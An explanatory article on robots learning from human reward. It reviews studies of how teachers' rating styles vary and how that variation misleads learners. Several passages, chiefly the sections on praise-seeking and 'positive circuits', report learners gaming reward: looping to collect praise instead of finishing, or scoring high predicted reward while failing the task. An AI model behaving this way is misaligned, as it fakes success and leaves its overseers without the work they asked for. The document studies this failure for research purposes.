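# How people differ in rewarding a learning robot, and what this does to its learning

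## What happens when a person rewards a robot as it learns?

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that rates the result, and shifts towards the actions that bring higher numbers. Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces the number. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person produces it instead, by watching the robot and pressing a button, moving a slider or saying "good" or "bad". That person is the teacher, and the signal is a human reward, which many researchers also call evaluative feedback. A teacher does not need to know how to program or even be able to do the task. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the teacher to a sports coach, who can help an athlete without being able to play as well.

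### An arm that sorts cubes

Dromnelle, Girard and colleagues (2020), in *Coping with the variability in humans reward during simulated human-robot interactions*, simulated a mechanical arm at a table with a red, a green and a blue cube and three boxes in the same colours. The arm has to put each cube in the box of its own colour. A *state* is the situation the arm is in, which here means whether each cube is on the table, in a particular box or in the arm's hand. The hand holds at most one cube, so there are 112 states. In each state the arm chooses among seven *actions*. Three of them pick up a cube, and the other four put the cube in hand into one of the boxes or back on the table. When all three cubes are in the right boxes, the arm receives a reward of 1, and the cubes go back to the table for another round. This is a *task reward*, which the environment gives automatically.

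The arm's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. It starts without a good one, and finding one is hard because even a perfect round brings no reward until the sixth move (three pick-ups and three drops). Action values let the arm credit earlier moves, such as the first pick-up, for that later reward. The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the total future reward that the arm can expect after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. Dromnelle and colleagues set γ to 0.9 in the simpler of their two learners. If we count only the reward at the end of the current round, the last correct drop then has a value of 1, the pick-up before it 0.9, and the first pick-up 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. With γ at 0, the first five moves would all have a value of 0.

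The arm has to discover these values by acting. After every action it corrects its old estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the "max" term is the value of the best action available there. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. In the simulation α was 0.6, so the first successful round raises the value of the last drop from 0 to 0.6. The value of the pick-up before it stays at 0 until the arm next passes through the same state and picks up the same cube, when it rises to about 0.32 (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.6). The first pick-up takes several more rounds to gain any value.

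Early on, the arm has to *explore*, because it has hardly tried most actions and can't yet rely on its estimates of their value. One common method is to act at random a small fraction of the time. The simulated arm instead chose every action at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/τ), so it chose actions with higher estimates more often but still sometimes tried the others. Lowering the "temperature" τ makes the probabilities more unequal. Dromnelle and colleagues set τ to 0.02, which makes an action about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one whose estimate is 0.02 lower.

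### A person across the table

If a person sits opposite the arm and rates each drop, the arm no longer has to wait until the end of the round to learn whether a drop was good. But it also loses much of what it could rely on in the simulation.

A robot gets few rewards when a person has to give them. In *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (Tarakli, Vinanzi and colleagues, 2025), children aged eight and nine taught French to a small humanoid robot in their classroom. Each child judged 15 answers per session, whereas Dromnelle and colleagues compared their learners after 10,000 actions. The children also made mistakes, marking the robot's answers correctly 89% of the time in a vocabulary game and 74% in a grammar game. Longer sessions are not an easy way to get more rewards. Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, warn that long sessions tire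 people and that teachers tend to give less feedback as the learning goes on.

Engineers also can't pause to retune the robot while a person is teaching it. Settings such as α and τ matter a great deal, and engineers normally find good ones by running the same task many times. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, did this for the automatic learner they used as a comparison, changing one setting at a time through fifty or more passes. With a live teacher, every pass would require another teaching session, and the best settings might differ for the next teacher. Dromnelle and colleagues therefore ask that a robot learn from any user, "generous or stingy", without anyone reconfiguring it.

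The third difference is that the robot's behaviour changes while the teacher is judging it. A programmed reward of 1 for a sorted table means the same in round 500 as in round 1, but a person who has watched the arm fumble for ten minutes may be delighted by a drop that would have seemed ordinary from a skilled arm. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) describes this as adaptation in both directions. The robot adjusts to the person's feedback and the person responds to the adjusted robot, so the way the person gives rewards keeps changing. The review covers 20 studies in which real people gave feedback to robots. In several of these, the researchers trained the robot before any person gave feedback, often in simulation, so that the teacher's few rewards could adjust a policy that already worked. The evidence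 is limited, however, because half of the 20 studies had fewer than 25 participants, which is not many for finding out how people differ.

### TAMER, the baseline learner

Knox and Stone introduced TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement") in 2009, and many methods for learning from human reward build on it or are compared with it. A teacher who sees the arm drop the red cube into the blue box knows that this spoils the round and can object at once. Because the teacher's reward already takes later consequences into account, a robot using TAMER doesn't need to work them out by passing values back from the end of the round. It only has to predict the reward the teacher would give for each action in each state. It does this by fitting a function, called a *reward model*, to examples of the teacher's rewards.

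The procedure is a loop:

1. The robot notes the state it was in and the action it has just taken.
2. It collects any human reward, h, that the teacher has given since the previous step.
3. If there is one, the robot compares h with its prediction for that action and moves the prediction towards h. If there is none, it changes nothing, since the teacher may be looking elsewhere or may have stopped teaching.
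4. In the new state, it takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

In the classroom study the third step was a single line of arithmetic, with h equal to +1 when the child pressed "correct" and −1 for "incorrect":

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ h − Q(s, a) ]

Unlike the arm's rule above, this one has no term for the next state, so TAMER in effect uses a discount factor of 0. If α = 0.5, for example, three approvals in a row raise a prediction from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and one disapproval then lowers it to about −0.06. With only 15 button presses, a single mistaken one can undo much of what the robot has learned.

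Designers had been moving toward a discount factor of 0 for some time. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) reviewed earlier systems that learned from people and found discount factors mostly between 0.7 and 0.9, whereas designers rarely go below 0.9 with programmed rewards.

In the fourth step, the robot doesn't choose actions at random, although the cube arm needed random choices to explore. Knox and Stone found that for many tasks the teacher gets the robot to explore. The teacher punishes a bad action until its predicted reward falls below that of another action, and the robot then tries the other one. This depends on the teacher punishing bad actions and knowing about the actions the robot has not tried yet.

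In the 2009 experiments, TAMER agents taught by people learned Tetris quickly but peaked at a much lower level than the best automatic method. Nine people taught the agents, which cleared about 66 lines per game on average by the third game. Most of the rival methods had not begun to learn at that point, but the best of them went on to clear hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

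Knox, Stone and Breazeal, in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, then moved TAMER onto a physical robot, Nexi. The teacher held a presentation remote with one button for +1 and another for −1. Nexi's state consisted of the distance and angle to an object that the teacher could move, and its actions were to turn left, turn right, go forward or stay put. Each of five behaviours, such as going up to the object or keeping a conversational distance from it, took roughly 5 to 27 minutes of active training. Knox was the only teacher, so the study shows that TAMER can work on a real robot but not how well it works with different people. Training failed most often because the object had left the range of the tracking cameras without the teacher noticing. Nexi kept acting on the object's last known position, while the teacher judged its actions by where the object actually was. Adding an audible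 alarm fixed this problem.

### What a reward might mean

TAMER rests on an assumption about what people mean by their rewards, and other methods assume something else. Three readings are in use:

- A human reward is a quantity to maximise, just like a task reward, and the robot should look for the behaviour that collects the most of it over time.
- A human reward is a label on the action, marking it as a good or bad thing to do in that state regardless of what the robot usually does.
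- A human reward is a comment relative to current performance, and measures how much better or worse the action was than what the robot does on average in that state.

The quantity in the last of these readings is called the *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the value of the state if the robot follows its current policy. TAMER is closest to reading feedback as a label. Its predictions can be finer than "good" or "bad", but it treats the teacher's opinion of an action as independent of how the robot has been behaving.

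These readings of feedback can conflict in ordinary situations. Suppose the arm usually drops the red cube into the blue box, but this time puts it back on the table. If the teacher's feedback is a label, it should be "wrong", since the cube belongs in the red box. A teacher who comments on progress may well praise the move, then object to it fifteen minutes later, when the arm has learned better. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, built their algorithm COACH for teachers who comment on progress. They also warn that a robot that simply maximises human reward may find a way to keep collecting praise without doing the job. No reading is safe for every teacher. According to Zhang and colleagues, tests with artificial feedback showed that whether such algorithms settle on a good policy depends critically on whether the feedback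 matches the reading they assume.

### Three teachers

People who understand a task the same way can still reward the robot very differently. For example, three people teaching the cube arm might agree on which box each cube goes in, but two of them rate each drop from 0 to 10 and the third only gives praise.

| Teacher | Right drop | Wrong drop |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 9 | 6 |
| Strict | 4 | 1 |
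| Quiet | praise | nothing |

The generous and strict teachers both score a right drop three points above a wrong one, so they express the same preference equally strongly. But the generous teacher scores a wrong drop two points higher than the strict teacher scores a right one. If the arm receives a 6 without information about who gave it, it has no way to determine whether to repeat the action. Binary feedback, a choice between good and bad, might have made these two teachers indistinguishable, but it would lose the finer detail that scalar feedback (a number on a scale) can carry. The quiet teacher's silence is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the action was wrong, that the arm should carry on, or that the teacher wasn't watching.

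Such habits make up a teacher's *reward style*, and styles differ in four ways. *Scale* is how high a person's rewards are and how far apart they are. The generous and strict teachers differ only in this. *Timing* is the delay between an action and its reward. Someone who presses the button two seconds late may be rewarding a drop when the arm is already reaching for the next cube. *Silence* is what a person means by giving no reward. *Consistency* is how steadily a person gives the same reward for the same behaviour. Pref-GUIDE (2025), a method for learning from live ratings, assumes that people's criteria shift during a session, so it compares ratings only within a short window of time. If the generous teacher gives a correct drop 9 at the start of the session and 7 at the end, the cause could be fatigue or a higher standard.

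## How differently do people reward the same behaviour?

During live teaching, a robot learns from its teacher's rewards, so two teachers soon see different behaviour. After a few minutes, one may be watching a much better robot than the other. Researchers who want to compare teachers therefore often record the robot first and show everyone the same recording.

If one person gives a clip 7 and another gives it 5, they may have different standards, or each may pick a number between 5 and 7 more or less at random. To find out which, researchers need the same people to judge the same clip twice. The distinction matters because a robot can learn a lasting difference between people and correct for it, but can only average out one person's random variation over many rewards. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022), a paper on how to model human feedback, points out that most learning methods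 assume people make random errors but have no bias. It argues that feedback also depends on the person and the context, and changes over time.

### A hundred clips, shown twice

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, ran such a test with 90 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The clips showed a partly trained robot arm trying to press a green button. Each three-second clip showed one movement of four or five centimetres, and the 100 clips made up six attempts, three of which failed. After each clip, half of the participants clicked "good" or "bad" and the other half chose a number from 0 to 10. Everyone then saw the same 100 clips again without being told they were repeats. Three robotics researchers who tried the study beforehand hadn't noticed the repetition.

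The table shows the average share of clips on which people agreed with their first judgement. The last column, added for comparison, shows the agreement expected from someone who picks answers at random, with every option equally likely.

| Feedback | Agreement with own first judgement | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.3% | 50% |
| Scalar, same number | 25.2% | 9% |
| Scalar, within one point | 58.2% | 26% |
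| Scalar, within two points | 77.7% | 40% |

People changed their rating of nearly a quarter of the clips even when they had only two options and the task was very simple. When they scored clips with numbers, they gave exactly the same score only a quarter of the time. Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in consistency between binary ratings and numerical scores when scores within two points of each other counted as agreement. That margin is generous, because a first score of 5 agrees with anything from 3 to 7, and a person who uses only 6, 7 and 8 can't disagree with themselves at all. This suggests that people's scores are roughly repeatable, but that a robot shouldn't give much weight to the difference between a 6 and a 7.

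Between the two sessions, the average reward rose for 48 of the 90 people and fell for 26, counting only shifts of more than 0.5 on the scalar group's ten-point scale or more than five "good" clicks in a hundred in the binary group. Chance alone would produce some of these shifts. If a typical binary teacher's 24 changed answers had gone in random directions, the average would have moved that far about three times in ten, but it did so for 33 of the 45 binary teachers. A stricter statistical test found a significant change in 42 of the 90 people, 15 in the binary group and 27 in the scalar group. Because some people became more generous and others harsher, a robot can't correct for the drift by subtracting the same amount from everyone's rewards.

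Yu and colleagues then used the same kind of test to compare each person with the 44 others in their group. On average, a binary teacher differed significantly from 58.1% of the others, and a scalar teacher from 84.4%. The test compares two people's overall sets of ratings and ignores which clip received which rating. The generous and strict teachers of the cube arm would count as different, although they agree about the drops. Two binary teachers who each call 60 clips good would count as alike, even if they chose different clips. The test therefore shows that most pairs of scalar teachers use the scale differently, but not how often they disagree about which movements were good.

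These percentages are less striking when compared with how much individual teachers changed. A third of the binary teachers and 60% of the scalar teachers gave rewards significantly differently between sessions. The comparison is rough because the figures are based on different numbers of tests, but it suggests that people have lasting styles and that those styles can change. The whole job took about half an hour, yet if a robot estimated a teacher's style in the first few minutes and never updated it, the estimate would often be out of date by the end.

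The scalar scores were unsteady, but they were not detectably worse than binary feedback as a guide to good actions. Yu and colleagues checked how well each person's feedback followed the robot's action values, its advantages and the ranking of its possible actions, and found no significant difference between the two kinds of feedback on any of these measures. This encouraged them to develop STEADY, a filter that converts each person's scores into a more usable form.

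The experiment covers scale and consistency but not timing or silence, because the web page waited for a click before showing the next clip. The robot also never changed in response to the ratings. Workers were only lightly screened, so some of the inconsistency may be inattention. An inattentive worker could also have looked perfectly consistent by clicking "good" 200 times in a row.

### Rewarding different things

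A robot could correct for a generous teacher by lowering that person's scores, but this wouldn't help if two teachers were looking at different things. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues had 36 people score a robot playing the card game Set. The player has to find three cards that are all the same or all different in each of four features: number, shape, colour and fill. Each board had only one solution. A wrong choice could be nearly right because it included one or two of the solution's cards, or because its cards followed the rule for some features. The robot followed a script, so everyone scored the same 34 choices on a scale of 1 to 10.

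Georgiou and colleagues fitted a formula to each person's scores:

score = constant + β₁ × (number of solution cards) + β₂ × (number of features that obey the rule)

The two weights, β₁ and β₂, differed widely from person to person. Nine people gave detectable weight only to the cards, seven only to the features, and 20 to both. If the robot picks three cards that obey the rule on three features, but none of them belongs to the solution, someone who counts features will always score the choice high and someone who counts cards will always score it low. On average, the formula accounted for 84% of the variation in a person's scores. That figure is somewhat inflated, because eight of the 34 choices were correct and nearly everyone gave those a 10, but the participants' explanations in interviews also fitted the formulas.

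To test whether these habits affect learning, the researchers trained a separate neural network on artificial scores from each person's formula. The trained networks solved between 3.2% and 100% of new boards. The artificial scores were perfectly consistent, so inconsistent scoring can't explain the failures.

People also disagree more about some behaviours than others. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2024), 18 people rated recorded runs of a robot making tea, step by step, on a scale from 0 to 100. After the last step of a flawless run, the average rating was 95, and the middle half of the ratings lay within a single point. In another run, the robot failed to pick up the stirrer but made the stirring motion anyway. The average rating was 23, and the middle half spread over 50 points. A robot that has just started to learn makes mistakes most of the time, so much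 of its feedback is on the kind of behaviour people disagree about.

A third run suggests one reason for the spread. The robot ruined the task by dropping the cup at the beginning, yet people gave its last step an average rating of 91. They were apparently judging the latest movement by itself. Another 18 people watched the same recordings and estimated how much of the task was complete, and their average for that step was 23. These estimates varied less between people than the ratings did in all four flawed runs, although the difference was statistically clear in only two. Some of the apparent difference in taste may therefore come from a vague question, which a designer can fix.

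Designers can also let people choose how many rating levels to use. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, did this with eight people who rated clips of simulated robots. The participants used between 4 and 12 levels, and some used certain levels only once. Participants also often gave different ratings to clips in which the robot had earned about the same task reward.

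### Teaching a robot that learns

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, studied 18 people who taught an on-screen robot, Sophie, while it learned. Sophie had to learn to bake a cake in a kitchen by putting flour and eggs into a bowl, stirring them, pouring the batter into a tray and putting the tray in the oven. Its world had about 10,000 states, and it updated its action values by the same rule as the cube arm, with a discount factor of 0.75. Teachers could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any time by dragging the mouse up or down, while Sophie kept acting. They could click on an object first to show that the reward was about that object. Teachers were told that these messages were feedback and that they could not tell Sophie what to do. All but one of the 18 successfully taught the task.

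Many of them tried to tell Sophie what to do anyway. The clearest evidence is that 15 of the 18 people gave a positive reward for an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie was facing it. An empty bowl or tray there was not progress on the task, so the reward could only mean "use this next". For eight people, fewer than half of their object rewards were for the object Sophie had used last. A reward for something the robot has yet to do is called an *anticipatory reward*. The learning rule did not account for such rewards and credited them to whatever Sophie had just done. Clicking on objects encourages pointing, though, so teachers with a simple good/bad button might give fewer anticipatory rewards.

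On average, 69.8% of the teachers' rewards were positive. Most teachers gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage Sophie, and several said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Another explanation the researchers offer is that people may have given up on criticism because Sophie didn't visibly react to it.

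Later experiments found the same tendency and suggest that it depends partly on the set-up. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025), 14 people judged recordings of a robot arm that failed half of its attempts, yet still gave more positive than negative feedback. The average ratio of positive to negative feedback was 2.65 when the robot had a cute face with large eyes and 1.71 when it had a plainer one. With so few people, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.061).

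Coroiu and colleagues compared feedback people gave when prompted with feedback they gave at moments they chose. Participants sorted crates in a virtual-reality workshop and judged whether a robot kept enough distance from others. Their judgements were positive 93% of the time when the system asked for them and 78% of the time when people chose when to give them. The people who chose for themselves gave fewer judgements, about five each against nine, and varied more in how many they gave and how positive they were. Their judgements also better matched how safe they later said they had felt. A robot learns little from the approval of someone who approves of nearly everything, and prompting seems to produce more such approvals. Four of the 48 participants gave no feedback.

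In Sophie's kitchen, the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of the session, and many people ended up giving about one reward for every action. Thomaz and colleagues had expected the decline in rewards that Akalin and Loutfi warn of. In interviews, participants said they had realised that their rewards were helping even when Sophie showed no immediate response. They also used object rewards less and less, having correctly noticed that these had no special effect. In both cases, people adjusted their teaching to how they thought Sophie learned. The rise in rewards may not carry over to longer or duller jobs, since these teachers stopped whenever they liked and earned more if Sophie did well.

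Such adjustments make inconsistency harder to interpret, since a lower reward may be a slip or a response to the robot's progress. MacGlashan and colleagues tested the second possibility with a virtual dog. In *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026) write that it is unclear how this back-and-forth affects how well people teach robots, and they propose a scale for classifying how closely teaching and learning are linked.

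### Simulated teachers

Testing a learning algorithm may take thousands of training runs, far more than people could supervise. Designers often use an *oracle* instead, a program that already has a good solution to the task and rewards the learner accordingly. Huang, Aronson and Short (2024), in *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs*, examined 18 papers on robots that learn from feedback and found that 13 used oracles. Three of those 13 involved no human teachers. Most of the oracles judged the robot immediately and never made a mistake.

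A test with such an oracle shows whether an algorithm can learn from perfect rewards, but not how it handles rewards that are late, missing or given for a mediocre action. Two algorithms that perform equally well with the oracle could therefore perform very differently with people.

Huang and colleagues therefore add five adjustable settings to an oracle that gives binary feedback:

- **Frequency** is the share of the robot's actions that receive feedback.
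- **Delay** is the average time between the start of the robot's latest action and the feedback.
- **Accuracy** is the share of all actions that receive correct feedback, meaning praise for the best available action and criticism for any other. Silence lowers it.
- **Strictness** is how good an action has to be before the teacher accepts it.
- **Bias** is ½ + ½ × (share of actions praised − share of actions that were the best available). A value of 0.5 is balanced. If the robot chooses the best action 40 times in 100 and the teacher praises 60 actions, the bias is 0.6.

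Huang and colleagues then changed one setting at a time and let the oracle train a simulated taxi to pick up and drop off a passenger on a small map. The learner combined TAMER with ordinary learning from task rewards. Rarer, later or less accurate feedback slowed learning. Lower strictness did more damage, and once the oracle accepted sufficiently poor actions, the taxi never learned the task. Bias mattered little in the long run unless the oracle gave only praise. The researchers suspect this was because the task was small and the training long, at 2,000 rounds. Bias mattered more in the first 250 rounds, when a person is likely to run out of patience.

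To see where real people fall on these settings, the researchers asked 22 participants to judge a robot arm trying to trap a small rolling robot under a cup. About half of the participants did not respond to every action, everyone took some time to react, and about 90% had a slight positive bias. Their measured accuracy was below the oracle's, but they were not necessarily wrong, because the measure compares them with a single best action and a person may see several good ways to reach the rolling robot.

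The strictness figures, mostly between 50% and 70%, are harder to interpret. The researchers ranked the possible actions from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and combined the average rank of the praised actions with that of the criticised ones:

strictness = ½ × [average rank of praised actions + (1 − average rank of criticised actions)]

Suppose the robot tries five actions equally often. A teacher who praises only the best action and one who praises the best three both score 0.81 on this formula. The formula measures how well a teacher separates better actions from worse ones, but it doesn't always show how good an action must be for the teacher to praise it.

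The participants also adjusted the five settings themselves, using sliders, until the oracle seemed to give feedback as they did. Their settings for bias matched their measured behaviour fairly well (a correlation of 0.63). Their settings for delay, strictness and accuracy did not correlate significantly with their behaviour, and seven people believed they reacted within a hundredth of a second. A robot that asked its teachers about their style would therefore get unreliable answers about most of these settings.

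The model describes how people differ from each other, but not how one person changes over time. One participant at first tolerated failed catches so that the robot could explore, then became stricter to make it faster. An oracle with a fixed strictness setting can't reproduce this change, even if its settings are human-like.

Simulated feedback can be a good guide to real feedback in some conditions. When Kharyal and colleagues trained simulated robots on ratings from their eight participants, the robots did only slightly worse than with error-free artificial ratings. The participants had instructions on which behaviours were better, and could replay a clip as often as they liked or skip it if unsure. The learning method mainly used the order of each person's ratings, so it mattered little that one person used 4 levels and another 12. A teacher who has to react while the robot keeps moving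 has none of these advantages.

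## Why does a different reward style lead a learner astray?

Most robots that learn from live rewards use the size of each reward, not only how the rewards rank. They compare rewards with 0, average them and add them up over time, and each of these operations goes wrong with some reward styles. The cube arm is simple enough to work through these failures by hand. The rewards in its examples are invented, so they show how a failure happens but not how common it is.

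### Scores that are all positive

Suppose the arm uses TAMER, is holding the red cube, and starts with a prediction of 0 for each of its four available actions. By chance it chooses the blue box. The generous teacher gives 9 for a right drop and 6 for a wrong one, so the arm receives a 6. With a learning rate of 0.5, its prediction for the blue box rises to 3, while the other three stay at 0. The blue box now has the highest prediction, so the arm chooses it again the next time it holds the red cube, and the prediction rises to 4.5. The arm never tries the red box, which would have earned it a 9.

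The strict teacher's 1 for a wrong drop would also make the arm repeat that drop, because 1 is above 0. Subtracting 5, the midpoint of the scale, from every score fixes this only for the strict teacher. A wrong drop then counts as −4 and a right one as −1, so the arm gives up each wrong drop after one try and settles on the red box, which has the least negative prediction. With the generous teacher, a wrong drop still counts as +1, so the arm keeps repeating it.

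Subtracting the top score, 10, would free the arm with either teacher, because any action it had tried would look worse than one it hadn't. But the arm would then have to try every action, including 192 drops, since it holds a cube in 48 of its 112 states and has four places to put it each time. Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, considered an equivalent fix, starting the robot with optimistic predictions, and rejected it for complex tasks. A robot that explores so thoroughly often acts against its teacher's feedback. It seems unable to learn, and the teacher gets frustrated and tired. Subtracting each person's average would require less exploration, if the robot can estimate that average.

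### Scores that are close together or far apart

If a teacher doubles every score, all of TAMER's predictions double and the highest one is still the highest. The change does matter to a robot that chooses at random and favours actions with higher estimates, as the simulated cube arm did. With two actions to choose from, such a robot takes the better one with probability

P(better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap/τ))

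where the gap is the difference between the two estimates and τ is the temperature. With τ = 1, this gives:

| Gap | Better action | Worse action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | about once in 4 choices |
| 3 | 95% | about once in 21 choices |
| 10 | 99.995% | about once in 22,000 choices |

If a teacher scores good and bad actions one point apart, the robot chooses the wrong one more than a quarter of the time, however long the lesson lasts. If a teacher scores them 10 points apart, the robot almost stops exploring once its estimates come close to the scores. It may then never discover a better action if this teacher gives a 10 for a passable one. No single temperature suits both teachers, and a temperature that suits task rewards may suit neither. Dromnelle and colleagues, for example, used a τ of 0.02 with a task reward of 1. At that temperature, a three-point gap would make the odds against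 choosing the worse action more than 10⁶⁵ to 1.

Random choice does eventually lead the arm to try boxes other than the blue one, which the generous teacher rewarded with 6, but this happens slowly. When the prediction for the blue box has reached 6 and the other three are still at 0, an arm with τ = 1 chooses the red box about once in 400 tries. A session in the classroom study allowed far fewer tries than that.

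### Rewards for going in circles

A far-sighted robot, with a discount factor above 0, also counts the rewards that come later. This exposes it to a problem that TAMER doesn't have. Suppose the arm is holding the last cube. The teacher gives 4 for putting it in the right box, which ends the task. If the arm puts the cube back on the table, the teacher gives no feedback, which the arm treats as 0. If it then picks the cube up again, the teacher gives 1, because picking up a cube is sensible.

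With γ = 0.9, the arm can box the cube at once for a value of 4. Or it can put the cube back for 0, pick it up for 1 (worth 0.9 after one step of delay) and then box it for 4 (worth 3.24 after two), which makes 4.14. The detour is worth more. When the arm holds the cube again, the comparison is exactly the same, so it takes the detour again and never finishes. If V is the value of going round for ever, then

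V = 0 + 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 × V), so V = 0.9 / 0.19 ≈ 4.74

If the teacher instead gives −1 for putting the cube back, the loop is worth (−1 + 0.9) / 0.19, or about −0.53, so the arm puts the cube in the box. The two teachers want the same thing and praise the same moves. The only difference is that the second teacher punishes a step backwards, which the first ignores.

The result also depends on the discount factor, γ. If the trainer stays silent when the arm puts the cube back, the arm finishes the task when γ is below about 0.88, but at 0.99 the loop is worth nearly 50. Knox and Stone call such a loop a *positive circuit*, a sequence of actions that returns the robot to where it started with a net gain in reward. They point out that at γ = 1 the loop's value is infinite, so no reward for finishing can exceed it.

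A generous teacher makes loops more attractive, because the arm collects the extra reward at every step if it keeps looping but only once if it finishes. If the teacher adds one point to every step, so that boxing the cube earns 5 points, putting it back 1 and picking it up 2, the loop is worth about 14.7 points and finishing is worth only 5.

This imbalance disappears if the work continues after the cube is in its box. Suppose a new cube then appears on the table, and the teacher again gives 1 for picking it up. With the original rewards, boxing one cube after another is worth (4 + 0.9) / 0.19, or about 25.8, compared with 4.74 for the loop. An extra point on every step adds 10 to both values, so boxing cubes is still the better choice.

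### Praise that makes an action less likely

TAMER ignores later rewards, so it avoids loops, but a teacher's praise for an action can cause it to unlearn that action. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the teacher could strengthen a reward by quickly pressing the button several times.

The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. The researchers first taught it to stay by showing it the ball alone and giving it many rapid rewards. Then they taught it to drive forward by showing it the cylinder alone. When they showed it both objects, the robot correctly stayed still. They rewarded this with a single press, and the robot drove forward.

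TAMER treats each reward as an example of what it should predict for that action. Suppose that, with both objects in view, it predicted a reward of 5 for staying and 4 for driving forward. With a learning rate of 0.5, a reward of 1 lowers the prediction for staying from 5 to 3, so driving forward now has the higher prediction. The teacher meant the single press as approval, but it lowered the prediction because the reward was smaller than predicted.

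MacGlashan and colleagues built this scenario to demonstrate the problem, and TAMER consistently unlearned the behaviour in it. They also saw TAMER forget earlier lessons when they trained the same robot on ordinary tasks, although one of the researchers was the only teacher. Their own algorithm, COACH, does not unlearn in this way, because any positive reward strengthens the action.

### Harmless differences

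Some differences between teachers have no effect on what a robot ends up doing. The table covers two simple changes. The far-sighted robots in it always take the action with the highest estimated value.

| Learner | Same amount added to every reward | Every reward multiplied by the same positive number |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Harmless once it has learned about every action | Harmless |
| Immediate reward, random choice | Harmless once it has learned about every action | Changes how much it explores |
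| Far-sighted, task ends at the goal | Can create or remove a loop | Harmless |
| Far-sighted, task continues after the goal | Best behaviour stays the same | Harmless |

The generous and strict teachers' scores differ by five points on every drop, so a TAMER robot that already knew all the drops would end up treating the two teachers alike. Real differences are seldom so regular. If a person adds a point to every reward but stays silent as often as before, the silent steps still count as 0, so not every step gains a point and the guarantee for continuing tasks no longer applies. The table also doesn't cover a teacher whose praise shrinks for one action but not for others, as it did for the TurtleBot.

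### Do real teachers create loops?

Loops are likely only if people's rewards are mostly positive. Knox and Stone checked whether they are, using data from 46 people who had taught TAMER agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car. Of these, 45 gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts of each. Eight of the people teaching Tetris could not get their agents to clear ten lines a game, yet still rewarded them more than they punished them.

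The car had to rock back and forth between two hills to get to the top of one. Knox and Stone had a far-sighted learner practise for 4,000 rounds on each of the reward models that TAMER had learned from 19 of these teachers. With γ = 1, all 19 cars ended with the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. Yet in all 19 cases the car collected more predicted human reward per round with γ = 1 than with γ = 0, so the learner was failing at the task while succeeding at maximising reward. One weakness of this test is that the teachers had originally taught short-sighted agents and might have rewarded a far-sighted one differently.

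In the next experiment, people therefore taught the far-sighted robot live. The simulated robot had to find its way through a maze of 30 cells, and the shortest route to the goal took 19 steps. Teachers recruited on Mechanical Turk pressed one key for +1 and another for −1. The robot learned a reward model as TAMER does, but recalculated the value of every cell about 40 times per step, so its plan was always close to the best one for the rewards so far. Any failure would then come from what the robot was trying to maximise, not from slow learning.

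Knox and Stone randomly assigned each person to a robot with a γ of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and analysed the results of 42 people. The higher γ was, the fewer robots reached the goal all five times. Compared with γ = 0, the drop was statistically significant at 0.9 (p = 0.03) and at 1 (p = 0.0006), but not at 0.7. Each group had only 7 to 10 people. The researchers found at least one loop in the learned rewards in 35 of the 42 cases. Even among people who mostly punished, half created a loop. All seven people who created no loops gave well under one unit of positive reward for each unit of negative reward.

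Knox and Stone then changed only what happened at the goal. The robot now went straight from the goal back to the start and counted the next round's rewards as a consequence of reaching the goal. With 107 new teachers, success was generally high for every γ below 1 and did not differ significantly between these groups. Far-sighted learning from live human reward can therefore work if the robot also counts the rewards that come after it finishes the task.

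A high γ also helps a robot cope with change. Knox and Stone blocked the route near the goal for robots that had learned it. Of the 19 robots with γ = 0.99, 9 found another way round, while none with γ below 0.9 did. When the robots were started from each of ten cells off the usual route, 18 of the 19 with γ = 0.99 reached the goal every time, and robots with lower γ did so less often. Some of that difference may come from having explored different cells during training. Still, a robot that considers only immediate reward learns what to do in each place but not the goal those actions serve, so the teacher has to correct it wherever something changes.

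The maze was small enough for the robot to recalculate the value of every cell, which is impossible in most real tasks. Knox and Stone tested a more practical version that mainly updated cells near the robot. Even with the continuing task, this version took a median of 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70 for the full version. They suspect it had the same problem as the arm with the generous teacher. All values started at 0 and most rewards were positive, so the robot rated familiar cells above unknown ones.

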